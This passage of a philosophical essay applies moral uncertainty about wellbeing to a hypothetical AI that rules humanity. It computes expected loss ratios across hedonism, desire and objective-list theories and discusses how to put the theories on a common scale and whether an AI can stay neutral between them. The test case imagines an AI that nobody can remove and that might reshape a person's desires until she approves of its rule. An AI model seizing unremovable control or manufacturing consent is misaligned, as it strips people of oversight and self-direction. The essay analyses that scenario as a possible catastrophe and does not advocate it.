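The figure falls to 0.32 if she moves 0.2 of her probability from the list to hedonism, or if she keeps her probabilities but uses the more generous list, on which the ratio was 0.4. So she has as much reason to work out the details of the list as to decide how likely it is to be true. If the AI allowed only a tenth of the population, the original probabilities would give 0.94, and her doubts about wellbeing would hardly matter.

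An average can also hide the risk that worries her. Her average loss of 0.44 is below a threshold of 0.5 for an existential catastrophe. Yet she thinks the AI's rule is 60% likely to be such a catastrophe, because the list theory puts the loss at 0.6. A cautious person might give that probability more weight than the average.

### Is a hedonist's unit as big as a list theorist's?

The calculation divides by the difference in value between extinction and the best future, which removes the units but assumes that this difference is equally large on every theory. Hedonists measure it in pleasure and desire theorists in the strength of satisfied desires, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

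Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this problem for theories about the value of whole futures, in an essay that also appears in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They set extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, and get about 0.533 when they average three theories on which a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0001. They call this choice of scale "entirely arbitrary".

If *p* is the probability of a theory and *w* is how much is at stake on it, the expected loss ratio becomes

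L = Σ(p × w × L) / Σ(p × w),

where the L on the right is each theory's own ratio. One way to choose *w* is to assume that the theories agree about how good a typical life today is, and then ask each how many times better the best feasible life would be. The rows below use the same probabilities as before and invented answers to that question.

| Common scale | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list | Expected loss ratio |
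|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Best life compared with today, if pleasure could grow enormously | 50 | 2 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Best life compared with today, if other goods could grow more than pleasure | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.55 |

In the second row, hedonism dominates the result although it is probably false, because so much pleasure is at stake if it is true. In the third row, the loss from the AI's rule is more than half the loss from extinction. The person's opinions about Ana and the theories are the same in every row.

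Equal stakes can also give too much influence to a theory on which extinction hardly matters. On one count, Viktor's ratio was 5.7, partly because he had only 12 points to lose through extinction. If our undecided person gives a theory with those figures a probability of 0.05, and reduces the other three in proportion, the average ratio rises from 0.44 to 0.70. If she instead counts points directly, with 100 points at stake on each of the other theories, it rises only to 0.47.

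Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the best future should fix the scale. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that humanity could affect over a billion times more of the universe than people had thought. If the best future fixed the scale, that discovery would have cut the weight of theories on which value grows without limit to less than a billionth of what it had been, even for choices that have nothing to do with distant galaxies.

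One alternative is to adjust the theories so that the values they give to possible outcomes are equally spread out, as measured by variance. If extinction, the AI's rule and the best future are equally likely, this gives a ratio of 0.45 for Ana, almost the same as before, but other sets of outcomes would give different results. Another is to compare the theories in pairs and look for something each pair agrees on, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is.

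The choice between these methods can reverse a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two options. The cautious one has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a near-best future. The bold one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. Fixing the scale by extinction and the best future strongly favours the cautious option and makes the bold one far worse than extinction. Equalising the variance makes the two nearly equal, while comparing theories in pairs clearly favours the bold one. An expected loss ratio for Ana therefore means little unless the scale is reported with it.

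### Can an AI decline to choose?

A designer might prefer to build an AI that doesn't take sides between the theories. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but without imposing any single idea of a good life. They point out that Aristotelians, Confucians and Buddhists disagree about what flourishing is, so they would let people and communities decide what an AI should help them pursue.

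This works fairly well for private choices. An AI could help Teresa find time to pray and give Viktor hard problems to solve without deciding which of them has the better life. It works less well for deciding who rules, because Teresa and Viktor have to live under the same arrangement. If the AI governs, Viktor loses most of what he values, and if humans govern, they may make mistakes that take away some of Teresa's comfort.

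Letting people decide for themselves isn't neutral between the theories either. By Bentham's sum, Ana was better off deceived than informed, so an AI that tells her the truth because her life is hers to direct has rejected the hedonist's advice. An AI that changed her desires until she approved of its rule could claim her consent, but only by ignoring the objection that the AI itself had produced her approval.

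Laukkonen and colleagues write that designing AI becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice" when values are fundamentally opposed, and they don't claim to be neutral. They would favour values that leave room for liberty and disagreement, though they accept that some cultures reject even those.

The choice needn't be permanent if people can remove the AI and change their minds. In the test case, nobody can remove it, so it has to act on some answer for everyone, even if its designers never chose one.
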